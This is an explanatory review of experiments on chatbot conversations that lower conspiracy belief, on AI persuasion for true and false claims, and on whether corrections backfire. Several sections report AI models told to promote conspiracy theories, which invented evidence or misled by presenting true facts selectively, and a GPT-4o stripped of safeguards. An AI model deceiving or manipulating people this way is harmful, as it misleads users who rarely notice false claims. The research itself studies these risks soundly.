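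In September, Costello and colleagues released a corrected archive whose screening reduces the sample from the 2,190 believers reported in the original paper to 2,094, of whom 2,044 have complete ratings from before and after the conversation. The correction also limits the analysis of protest intentions to one of the two waves of the second experiment. It calculates the main margins of error with a more conventional method than the one described in the article. This method can make the intervals wider or narrower but doesn't change the estimates.

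The main conclusions have not changed. The archive's summary still reports a fall of about 20% in belief, an effect after two months, and smaller effects on other conspiracy theories. It does not give corrected values for the 16.8 and 12.3 points, so those are the original estimates and the corrected ones may differ somewhat.

Data unaffected by the errors offer better reassurance. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the comparison with new participants and a newer model, GPT-5.2, and found that the dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did. It is reasonable to expect an effect of about 12 or 13 points for this kind of participant, whatever the exact corrected figures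 for 2024.

### Taking the dialogue apart

The 2024 experiments did not establish why the dialogues worked. Participants might have found the evidence convincing, but they might also have trusted the AI because it seemed neutral, enjoyed its friendly manner, or given in to the length of its replies. *Just the Facts* tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Its first experiment assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the procedure, all using GPT-4.

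| What the researchers did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Kept the original dialogue | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Left participants' evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
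| Asked for the first rating before participants explained their evidence | 10.3 |
| Told the AI not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the original. When the AI could not use evidence or reasoning, it still told people that their theory was false, but used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

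Even the 3.8 points may overstate this approach's effect. The first experiment didn't compare it with an unrelated chat, and in the second, belief fell by 1.4 points after such a chat.

In the version where the AI only informed people, its messages contained about as much factual rebuttal as the original ones but far less rapport-building, and belief fell by the same amount. Warmth was therefore not essential. Length was not essential either, since the short replies used about half as many words.

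The two versions that changed the rating procedure addressed a possible problem with the original, in which the statement people rated sometimes included their own evidence. Someone who wrote that "the waving flag proves the landings were faked" could lower their rating after changing their mind only about the flag. Removing the evidence from the statement made no clear difference, so this problem probably doesn't explain the results.

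The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of around 6 or 7 points, so friendliness or apparent neutrality could still add a few points undetected. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things at once, including specific facts, named sources and logical argument, so it is unclear which mattered most. The AI may also be poor at emotional persuasion when told not to reason, and a skilled human storyteller might do better than 3.8 points.

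Costello and colleagues also found that belief fell further when the AI's first message relied more on factual rebuttal or on sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear relationship with the result. Participants whose belief had fallen mostly attributed the change to the facts and logic. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between versions, because the AI's choice of arguments depended partly on what each person had written.

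The second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Some participants had three rounds of conversation with the AI, while others read a single message that answered the reasons they had given, with no chance to reply. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points and the single message by 11.8. The researchers estimate that the message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect, so the exchange may add something, but most of the change happened without it.

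Some results fit the theory less well. If people believe conspiracy theories because they haven't met good counterarguments, those who have already heard many counterarguments should move less, but the second experiment found no sign of this. Costello and colleagues suggest that people need the right counterevidence and may hear many arguments without encountering it. If so, participants who rated the counterarguments they had heard as weak should have moved the most when given better ones. They moved less than others, although the evidence for this difference was inconclusive. Perhaps people who are hard to persuade call every argument weak. Either way, the theory needs a measure of how good an argument is that doesn't depend on whether it persuaded people.

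The experiment also partly addresses Sherif's point about groups. Participants reported how many people close to them agreed with their theory. The dialogue's effect did not shrink reliably as that number rose, and it was still 7.3 points among the quarter of participants with the most agreement around them. But having friends who share a belief is different from belonging to an organisation that exists to defend it, like the temperance groups in the prohibition study.

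Evidence persuades people only if they believe it, and participants rarely have time to check what a chatbot tells them. Costello and colleagues found in separate experiments that AI can also raise belief in conspiracy theories, so although factual argument is important to persuasion, the facts a chatbot presents may be false.

### Prejudice and breaking news

Rabb and colleagues tested a harder case in January 2025, with 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. One group had a debunking dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second group chatted with the same AI about working from home. A third read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it.

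The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and 9.3 points more than the bare statement. These results are close to those for more familiar theories about assassinations and aliens, and they come from a different company's model. The effect was weaker among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic conspiracy theories overall.

Rabb and colleagues also asked how favourably participants saw Jews. On average this did not change, but most participants hadn't reported an unfavourable view to begin with. Among the 266 who had, the dialogue raised favourability by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the unrelated chat. This suggests that correcting a false belief can soften a prejudice connected to it. Because only about a fifth of the sample openly disliked Jews, the overall result is weaker evidence about committed antisemites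 than the study's subject might suggest.

About five weeks later, 896 participants came back. Average belief in the dialogue group had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 right after the conversation and was now 70.3. Belief in the comparison group had drifted down, so the gap between the groups narrowed. The researchers estimate that about half of the original effect remained.

New conspiracy theories pose a different problem, because an AI can't supply evidence that nobody has yet found. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested debunking dialogues within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 participants in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second all had conspiratorial views about the event.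 Each had a debunking dialogue with the AI, chatted with it about something else, or read a list of the known facts.

Compared with the unrelated chat, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death, roughly half the usual effect for older theories. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, which suggests that the list lowered belief by only a point or so.

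This is some of the best support for the claim that tailored corrections succeed where generic ones fail. The comparison is imperfect because the list gave facts about the event without arguing against any particular theory. A fairer test would compare the tailored dialogue with a well-written general rebuttal.

The Trump experiment also complicates the idea that facts are what change believers' minds. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, and the AI relied less on factual argument than in conversations about older theories. It spent more time pointing out how little anyone knew so soon after the event and asking people what evidence would support their suspicions. Participants became less sure there was a conspiracy but did not clearly become more trusting of the official explanation. Pointing out that a claim lacks support is still an appeal to reason, so this result fits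 the broader view that believers respond to argument, though not the view that they respond only to new information.

### Whether people defer to a machine

People might defer to a chatbot because they consider computers objective, much as the students in the poetry experiment deferred to T. S. Eliot. If so, the same words should be less persuasive coming from a person.

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an AI argued against the beliefs of 955 participants, some of whom thought they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by a similar amount in both groups. The full title of *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* adds "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI", which would make being seen as AI a slight handicap. In older research, too, people were less receptive to advice and corrections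 labelled as coming from AI.

Trust in AI makes some difference. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 participants, who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversation. The effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust. Among people with fairly low trust, the dialogue still lowered belief by 10.7 points.

If the source matters this little, a person with the same evidence might do as well as a chatbot. Boissin and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite show this, because an AI wrote the arguments in both cases. Few people could answer an unfamiliar theory in detail within a few seconds, and a human debunker might also lose patience.

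### Whether participants say what researchers want

Participants in all these studies can guess that the researchers hope to weaken their belief. Some may lower their rating to be polite or to avoid looking foolish, while privately believing as much as before.

Several results count against the idea that participants lowered their ratings to please the researchers. The standard instructions called the AI neutral and did not mention that it would try to persuade anyone. When the researchers told participants its aim, people eager to please should have lowered their ratings further, but the drop was if anything slightly smaller. The AI that avoided evidence made the wanted answer obvious by telling people plainly that their theory was false, yet it had little effect. The bare statement in the antisemitism study also made the wanted answer obvious, and it lowered belief by only about 4 points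 compared with the unrelated chat.

Rabb and colleagues conclude from their comparison that politeness can't explain the effect. That goes a little too far, because a person who has just read a thousand words of patient rebuttal may feel more pressure to concede than someone who has read one disapproving sentence. Politeness is less likely to explain the results at the two-month follow-up, since participants have less reason to keep up a pretence with a chatbot they talked to weeks ago, though they might remember what they said and want to be consistent. Records of what people read, shared or joined afterwards would be more convincing than another rating. Politeness probably accounts for a few points of the effect, but it would have to be oddly selective to account for all of it.

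### Who agrees to talk

People who take surveys for money may be more open to argument than the average believer. But the advertisements for these studies didn't mention conspiracy theories, so participants did not volunteer to have their beliefs challenged, and few left when they found out. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1% of the dialogue group dropped out, compared with 2.4% of the group that had an unrelated chat. The effect was still 12.5 points when every dropout was counted as unchanged.

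This accounts for people who drop out, but not for those who never join a survey panel. Across the two *Just the Facts* experiments, 56% of participants had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over, and participants were less religious than Americans overall. The researchers also removed people who wrote incoherent or careless answers. None of the studies tried to recruit people who attend conspiracy meetings or help run conspiracy groups, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogues might not work on them.

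The public version of the chatbot gives some idea of who uses it without being paid. Dollman found that 68% of the visitors who gave their politics leaned towards the Democrats, and that more had a doctorate than only a high school diploma. Most people who opened the site left without finishing a conversation. About a third of those who did finish asked the researchers not to use their data, and Dollman suspects that researchers would most like to study these wary users.

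A debunking chatbot could therefore work well on the people who use it but still reach few of the people it is meant for. Some believers may even see the invitation to use it as part of the conspiracy. Rabb and colleagues suggest disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions. The experiment that announced the AI's aim in advance indicates that this would make the chatbot only slightly less persuasive.

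## The view that AI persuades for falsehood as well as truth

If evidence changes people's minds, invented evidence should too, as long as they believe it. Suppose a man thinks it 50% likely that NASA staged the moon landings. A chatbot tells him about a leaked memo and a cameraman's confession, neither of which exists. If he considers each three times as likely to turn up if NASA staged the landings as if it didn't, his odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, and he is now 90% sure they were staged.

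He has reasoned just as well as the woman in the earlier example, whose confidence fell from 90% to 50% after she heard true explanations of the flag and the missing stars. Both weighed specific facts and changed their minds accordingly. If a researcher asked them why, both would credit the evidence.

If a chatbot can implant a false belief as easily as it can remove one, a successful debunking dialogue does not prove that the chatbot respected the person's judgment, because the person would have changed their mind whether or not the chatbot was honest. Success would count in the method's favour only if true arguments moved people more often or further than false ones. Testing that requires having the same AI argue for both true and false claims.

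### Arguing for and against the same theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested this view in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom had named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In three of them, the AI's instructions allowed it to make up evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

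The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to refuse almost nothing, and the second used the standard version. In the third, researchers told the standard version to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models from four companies.

| AI model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
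|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as persuasive when arguing for the theory as when arguing against it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. Lying more didn't reliably make the AI more persuasive. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, but the models differ in too many ways for this to show how lying affects persuasion.

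Participants in the first two experiments also preferred the AI that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial than the AI that argued against the theory. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI promoted a theory and by 0.37 after it argued against one. Costello and colleagues suggest that people enjoy hearing that their suspicions have some merit. Given these ratings, a person's sense that a chatbot treated them fairly is poor evidence that it did.

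These experiments don't show that AI can argue entrenched people into falsehoods. Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, and removed anyone whose explanation suggested firm belief or firm rejection. According to social judgment theory, the remaining participants should be easy to persuade because they have no settled position to defend. But debunking dialogues have worked on people who started out believing the theory. To show that AI is as good at convincing committed people of falsehoods as it is at debunking them, a researcher would need to recruit people who are sure that the moon landings happened and have an AI argue that they didn't.

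### Accurate facts and false conclusions

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them roughly unchanged. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory but didn't, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of the persuasive effect it had in the previous experiment. This comparison is between separately recruited groups, so it is less secure than one based on random assignment, but the difference is large.

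The instruction hurts the case for a false theory more because fewer true facts support it. Some usually do, however, and a persuader can mislead people by presenting those facts selectively, which psychologists call paltering.

A chatbot can mislead a listener using only true facts. For example, of ten true facts about the moon landings, two might seem strange and eight ordinary. The listener considers each strange fact twice as likely if NASA staged the landings as if it didn't, and each ordinary fact half as likely. A listener who starts at even odds that the landings were staged and hears all ten facts ends with odds of 2² × (1/2)⁸, or 1 to 64, which is a probability of about 1.5%. A listener who hears only the two strange facts, and mistakes them for a fair sample, ends at 4 to 1, or 80%.

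Costello and colleagues found signs that an AI can mislead people even when its claims are relatively accurate. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, promoting a theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. A fact-checker who looks at each claim separately would miss much of this deception.

The fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, shows that a developer can build a stricter one. Its instructions also allowed it to invent evidence for the theory, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly declined in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to convince. The other three companies' models followed the instructions in 88% to 97% of conversations.

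### Why persuasive chatbots become less accurate

A developer or campaign that wants a more persuasive chatbot may end up with a less truthful one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions and rate their agreement with it before and after. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation, and checked 466,769 of the AI's claims. They chose positions with moderate public support for their first set of topics, so many participants probably didn't hold entrenched views.

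Of the eight persuasive strategies tested, telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known psychological techniques did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on non-judgmental conversation about personal experience. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

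Training a model specifically to persuade also helped. The most successful method worked like this:

1. The researchers used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second AI model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind.
2. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies.
3. The second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive, and the participant saw only that reply.

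For freely downloadable models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. It made a small model that could run on a laptop at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add only about 1.6 points.

Giving the AI personal information about the participant added just 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages on American political issues were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Debunking may still work by answering each person's own reasons, since a chatbot can respond to what someone says during a conversation even if it knows nothing about them beforehand. Reasons for believing a conspiracy theory may also vary more than reasons for opposing a tax, in which case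 a ready-made argument would be more likely to miss them.

The changes that made the AI more persuasive generally made it less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Training models to imitate successful conversations improved their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without clearly making them more persuasive.

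Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would have an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all the versions they tested. It would make about 22.5 factual claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. Multiplying these averages gives roughly seven false claims per conversation, up from about one, which the listener would have to distinguish from about sixteen accurate ones, up from five.

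It isn't clear that the false claims make the AI more persuasive. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones didn't predict a larger effect. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it didn't become more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). An AI that tries to produce as many facts as possible may run out of accurate ones and start making false claims.

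However, the fabrication test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments are a better guide to cases where one side is plainly wrong, and in those experiments the freedom to lie seems to have helped a great deal. The topics probably explain the difference, since someone arguing for or against a new railway has plenty of true facts to choose from, while someone arguing that NASA staged the moon landings soon has to invent some.

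### Machines against expert persuaders

If persuasion depends partly on how many claims someone can make, a fast machine should beat even skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were typing to a person or an AI. In the main experiments they discussed British policy issues. These are the average effects compared with a chat about something non-political:

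| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

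The researchers then slowed the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 55 words that each took a minute and a half to send. At that pace, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell more than their ratings of how well it understood them. This fits the idea that the AI's advantage came from the information it gave, although the slower AI also wrote less and gave people more time to think of objections.

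Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up barely correlated with how much of what they read was inaccurate (0.05, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). Across kinds of persuader, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. These results strongly support the view that people respond to what looks like evidence, whether or not it is true.

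The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that raised money for that charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested whether AI is still more persuasive than people when it argues for wrong answers. People took a quiz while a human or AI partner tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Human partners who argued for wrong answers lowered accuracy to 62.4%, 7.8 percentage points below that of people who took the quiz alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it further. It also raised accuracy more than the human partners did when it argued for right answers.

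AI hasn't been more persuasive in every comparison. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The later experiments used several newer models and instructed them to give a lot of information, which may explain the different result. Those experiments also compared AI with people typing, so they don't show whether AI would be more persuasive than a good video or a conversation in person.

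### Conversations with voters

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested AI on people who already favoured a candidate. According to Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find*, the study covered the 2024 presidential election in the United States, with 2,306 participants, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. A chatbot argued for one of the candidates. It slightly strengthened support among people who already favoured that candidate and had a larger effect on those who didn't.

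In the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Some effects elsewhere were larger, and *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes shifts of 10 percentage points or more among opposition voters in many cases. Chatbots that discussed policies did better than those that discussed the candidates' personalities.

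Choosing a candidate isn't a matter of true or false, so these shifts don't show whether truth has an advantage. But the chatbots made less accurate claims when supporting right-wing positions, despite instructions to stay truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai discuss this in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), and Nature Asia (2025) quotes their concern that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge.

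Telling a chatbot to be truthful can therefore protect some people more than others. If two campaigns gave the same chatbot the same instructions to be truthful, one side's voters could still hear more falsehoods than the other's. Participants in this study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but those voters might not realise that they were hearing more falsehoods.

### What advantage the truth still has

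People who think good evidence changes believers' minds can accept most of these findings. A judge who convicts someone because of a forged document has been deceived, but hearing evidence is still a good way to run a trial. On this view, a change of mind alone can't show that a chatbot treated someone fairly, but the chatbot's accuracy and choice of facts can, and an outsider can check both. This leaves open whether lying to someone always counts as manipulating them.

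The conspiracy experiments also give some evidence that truth helps an AI persuade. In the first one, 16% of the people whose AI argued against a theory moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position, compared with 7% of those whose AI argued for one. If honest and dishonest chatbots were equally common, about 70% of changes that large would come from honest ones (16 ÷ 23), but dishonest ones would still cause the other 30%.

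Some of that difference may come from the rating scale. Participants started at 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise. Nobody who began above 60 could go up by 40 points. The fourth experiment found the same pattern with newer models, but it used the same scale and screening.

The difference was clearer in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may hesitate to spread doubtful claims because they worry about their reputation. That would slow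 the spread of a false belief, but someone who holds it might still refuse a vaccine because of it.

False beliefs were also easy to correct. After the first experiment, participants whose AI had promoted a theory were told that it might have lied to them, then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the first AI's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending nearly 6 points below where it had started. One person in the second experiment was 49% sure that the government controls people's behaviour with the trails behind aircraft. This rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. But these participants were told that the AI might have lied and were corrected straight away by an AI that had read the whole conversation. Someone misled at home would have none of these advantages.

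The best argument for optimism is that accuracy constraints weakened the promotion of false theories and did little or no harm to debunking. But they only work if the people who run the chatbot want them. A group that wants to mislead voters can download a small model, train it to be persuasive and leave the constraints out.

Confidence may give people some protection against AI arguments for falsehoods. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had an AI argue for either the right or the wrong answer. They found little sign overall that true answers were easier to argue for, but true answers did have an advantage among participants who were already very confident. This suggests that firmly held true beliefs might be harder for an AI to change than firmly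 held false ones. The result is only weak evidence about entrenched views, because being sure of a physics answer is very different from holding a belief tied to one's identity.

Participants learned to distrust an AI that was always wrong, but only if the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, it persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an AI that had always been right. Without feedback, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. Researchers can give people the correct answers to a quiz, but someone who asks a chatbot about the Kennedy assassination may never find out that it misled them.

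## Do corrections backfire?

Even a truthful chatbot could do harm if challenging a false belief made people hold it more firmly. Social judgment theory predicts that committed people may move away from a message they find objectionable. The best-known evidence that factual corrections have this effect comes from a small experiment about the Iraq war. Researchers have since tried many times to replicate the effect and have mostly failed.

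### The Iraq experiment

In autumn 2005, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq War. Some students read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, an official report that found Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. All the students then rated how strongly they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

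Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the article without the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among the other students, agreement fell from 22% to 13%.

Only 33 conservatives took part, so the jump amounts to about four or five people. The wording of the claim may also have contributed, because it explained why nobody had found the weapons. Conservatives who had just read that there were no weapons had more need for that explanation than those who hadn't.

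Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, reports that he and Reifler ran five experiments of this kind in 2005 and 2006 and saw a backfire in two. The second backfire involved the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue. Among 60 conservatives, 36% agreed with the claim without a correction and 67% agreed with one. *Processing political misinformation* reports that when the researchers tried the Iraq correction again in 2006, it brought conservatives closer to the facts. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives since the first test. They still found a backfire among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, an even smaller group.

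Nyhan and Reifler concluded in 2010 that corrections can sometimes increase false beliefs in the group most inclined to hold them. Their experiments did not support the claim that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs survive, but Nyhan complains that others have interpreted the paper this way.

### Looking for the effect again

In 2015 Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar result about vaccines among people who were very worried about side effects. They measured what people intended to do, so this was strictly a boomerang, not a backfire. Haglin repeated the experiment in 2017 with the same methods and questions and found no such effect, according to *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020).

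*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016; final version in *Political Behavior*, 2019) reports the largest search for backfire. Wood and Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrected claims on 52 polarised political issues, which they chose because backfire seemed most likely there. None of the corrections backfired. Nyhan and Reifler then joined them for another experiment, which found that correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, whichever candidate they supported.

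Swire-Thompson and her co-authors noticed that reported backfires almost always appeared in a subgroup, and that the subgroup differed from study to study. In one study it was Republicans, in another it was Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and in a third it was supporters of Sarah Palin who knew a lot about politics. Chance would produce this pattern if researchers looked at enough groups. Suppose a correction has no effect on anyone, and a researcher tests it separately in ten groups that don't overlap. Each group has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant rise in belief by accident. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

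A real backfire effect could be confined to a particular group, so a change in which subgroup shows the effect doesn't prove that it is spurious. But researchers who believe in such an effect should be able to name the group before they look at the results, and then find the effect in new participants.

### Whether repeating a claim strengthens it

The Iraq result is an example of what researchers call the worldview backfire effect. In theory, a correction threatens something a person cares about, so the person thinks up counterarguments and ends up more convinced of the original belief. This should happen most with beliefs that are strong and important.

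The familiarity backfire effect is the idea that a correction can strengthen a false belief by repeating it, even if the reader doesn't feel threatened. For example, "Eating apricot seeds does not cure cancer" links apricot seeds and cancer in the reader's mind. People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, a well-established finding called the illusory truth effect. If a reader forgets the "not" and remembers the rest, the correction might spread the error. This should be most likely when the claim is new to the reader and enough time has passed for the details to fade.

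The idea that corrections backfire comes mainly from an unpublished manuscript. Its authors reported that people who read a leaflet of myths and facts about the flu vaccine had less favourable attitudes to vaccination than people who did not see it. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the result. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a later attempt to reproduce a similar finding from 2017. The researchers added a version that labelled the myths as myths but gave no facts, because a bare denial should be the easiest correction to forget. They asked participants the same questions before they read the material, straight afterwards and a week later, and again found no backfire.

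*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* also tested whether correcting a claim people have never heard makes them believe it. The first experiment found a small familiarity backfire, and the researchers registered their plan for a second one in advance to see whether the effect would return. Overall, people who read a correction of a new claim did not believe the claim more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. Swire-Thompson and her co-authors also cite a combined analysis of ten studies, in which corrections that repeated the false claim worked about as well as those that didn't.

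This version matters little for a debunking dialogue, because the person raises the theory and already knows it well. It would matter more for a chatbot that warned people about conspiracy theories they had never asked about, though the evidence gives little cause for concern there either.

### Why some people always seem to move the wrong way

After almost any correction, some participants rate the false claim higher than before. A higher rating alone doesn't mean the correction backfired on that person, as a short calculation shows.

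Suppose a conversation truly lowers everyone's belief by 10 points on a 100-point scale. People can't report their beliefs exactly, so each rating also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10, which means that about two-thirds of ratings land within 10 points of the person's true belief. The change from the first rating to the second contains both errors. Their combined standard deviation is:

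√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1

A person will appear to become more certain whenever the net measurement error is upward and larger than the true fall of 10 points. That error has a standard deviation of 14.1 points, so it must exceed 0.71 standard deviations, which happens 24% of the time in a normal distribution. About a quarter of the participants therefore appear more certain, even though the conversation made every one of them less certain.

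| Standard deviation of the error in each rating | Share who appear to rise if everyone truly falls by 10 | Share who appear to rise if nobody truly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 50% |
| 10 points | 24% | 50% |
| 20 points | 36% | 50% |

The last column shows why researchers need a control group. A rise in 24% of people means the conversation worked if half of the control group rose, but without that comparison it would look like a serious side effect. In real control groups, fewer than 50% rise, because many people give exactly the same answer twice and those near the top of the scale have little room to rise. But error of this kind could easily explain why 17% of visitors to the public debunking chatbot finished more certain.

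Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, looked for this pattern in two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants. Participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. The claims ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, is made mainly of meat. Some participants read a correction of about 60 words after first rating each claim, and the rest read none.

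The researchers counted how often a rating rose by at least two points. In the first experiment, this happened for 12.7% of ratings with a correction and 24.0% without one. In the second, the figures were about 14% and 25%, although the article swaps the two. No claim in either experiment had a significantly higher rate of these increases among people who read the correction than among those who didn't.

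The share of corrected participants whose belief increased still varied widely between claims, from about 3% to 34%. The less consistently people in the control group rated a claim on the two occasions, the more often correcting it seemed to backfire. This explained 37% of the variation between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Claims that participants considered important were no more likely to show increases, and neither were claims they had believed strongly, although the worldview theory predicts that strongly believed claims would be. In the second experiment, the increases occurred mostly for claims that few people had believed initially.

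This last result probably reflects regression to the mean. A very low first rating is often low partly by chance, so the second tends to be higher even without an intervention. The opposite happens in debunking experiments that admit only people who rate their belief above 50. Some of those people qualify because their first rating was high by chance, and their ratings will fall even without debunking. Comparing the results with a control group corrects for both effects.

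The 2020 review had found another sign that poor measurement explained the backfire effects. Of the reported effects, 81% came from studies that measured belief with a single question. Single-question measures showed a backfire 37% of the time, compared with 8% for measures that combined several questions, where random errors partly cancel out.

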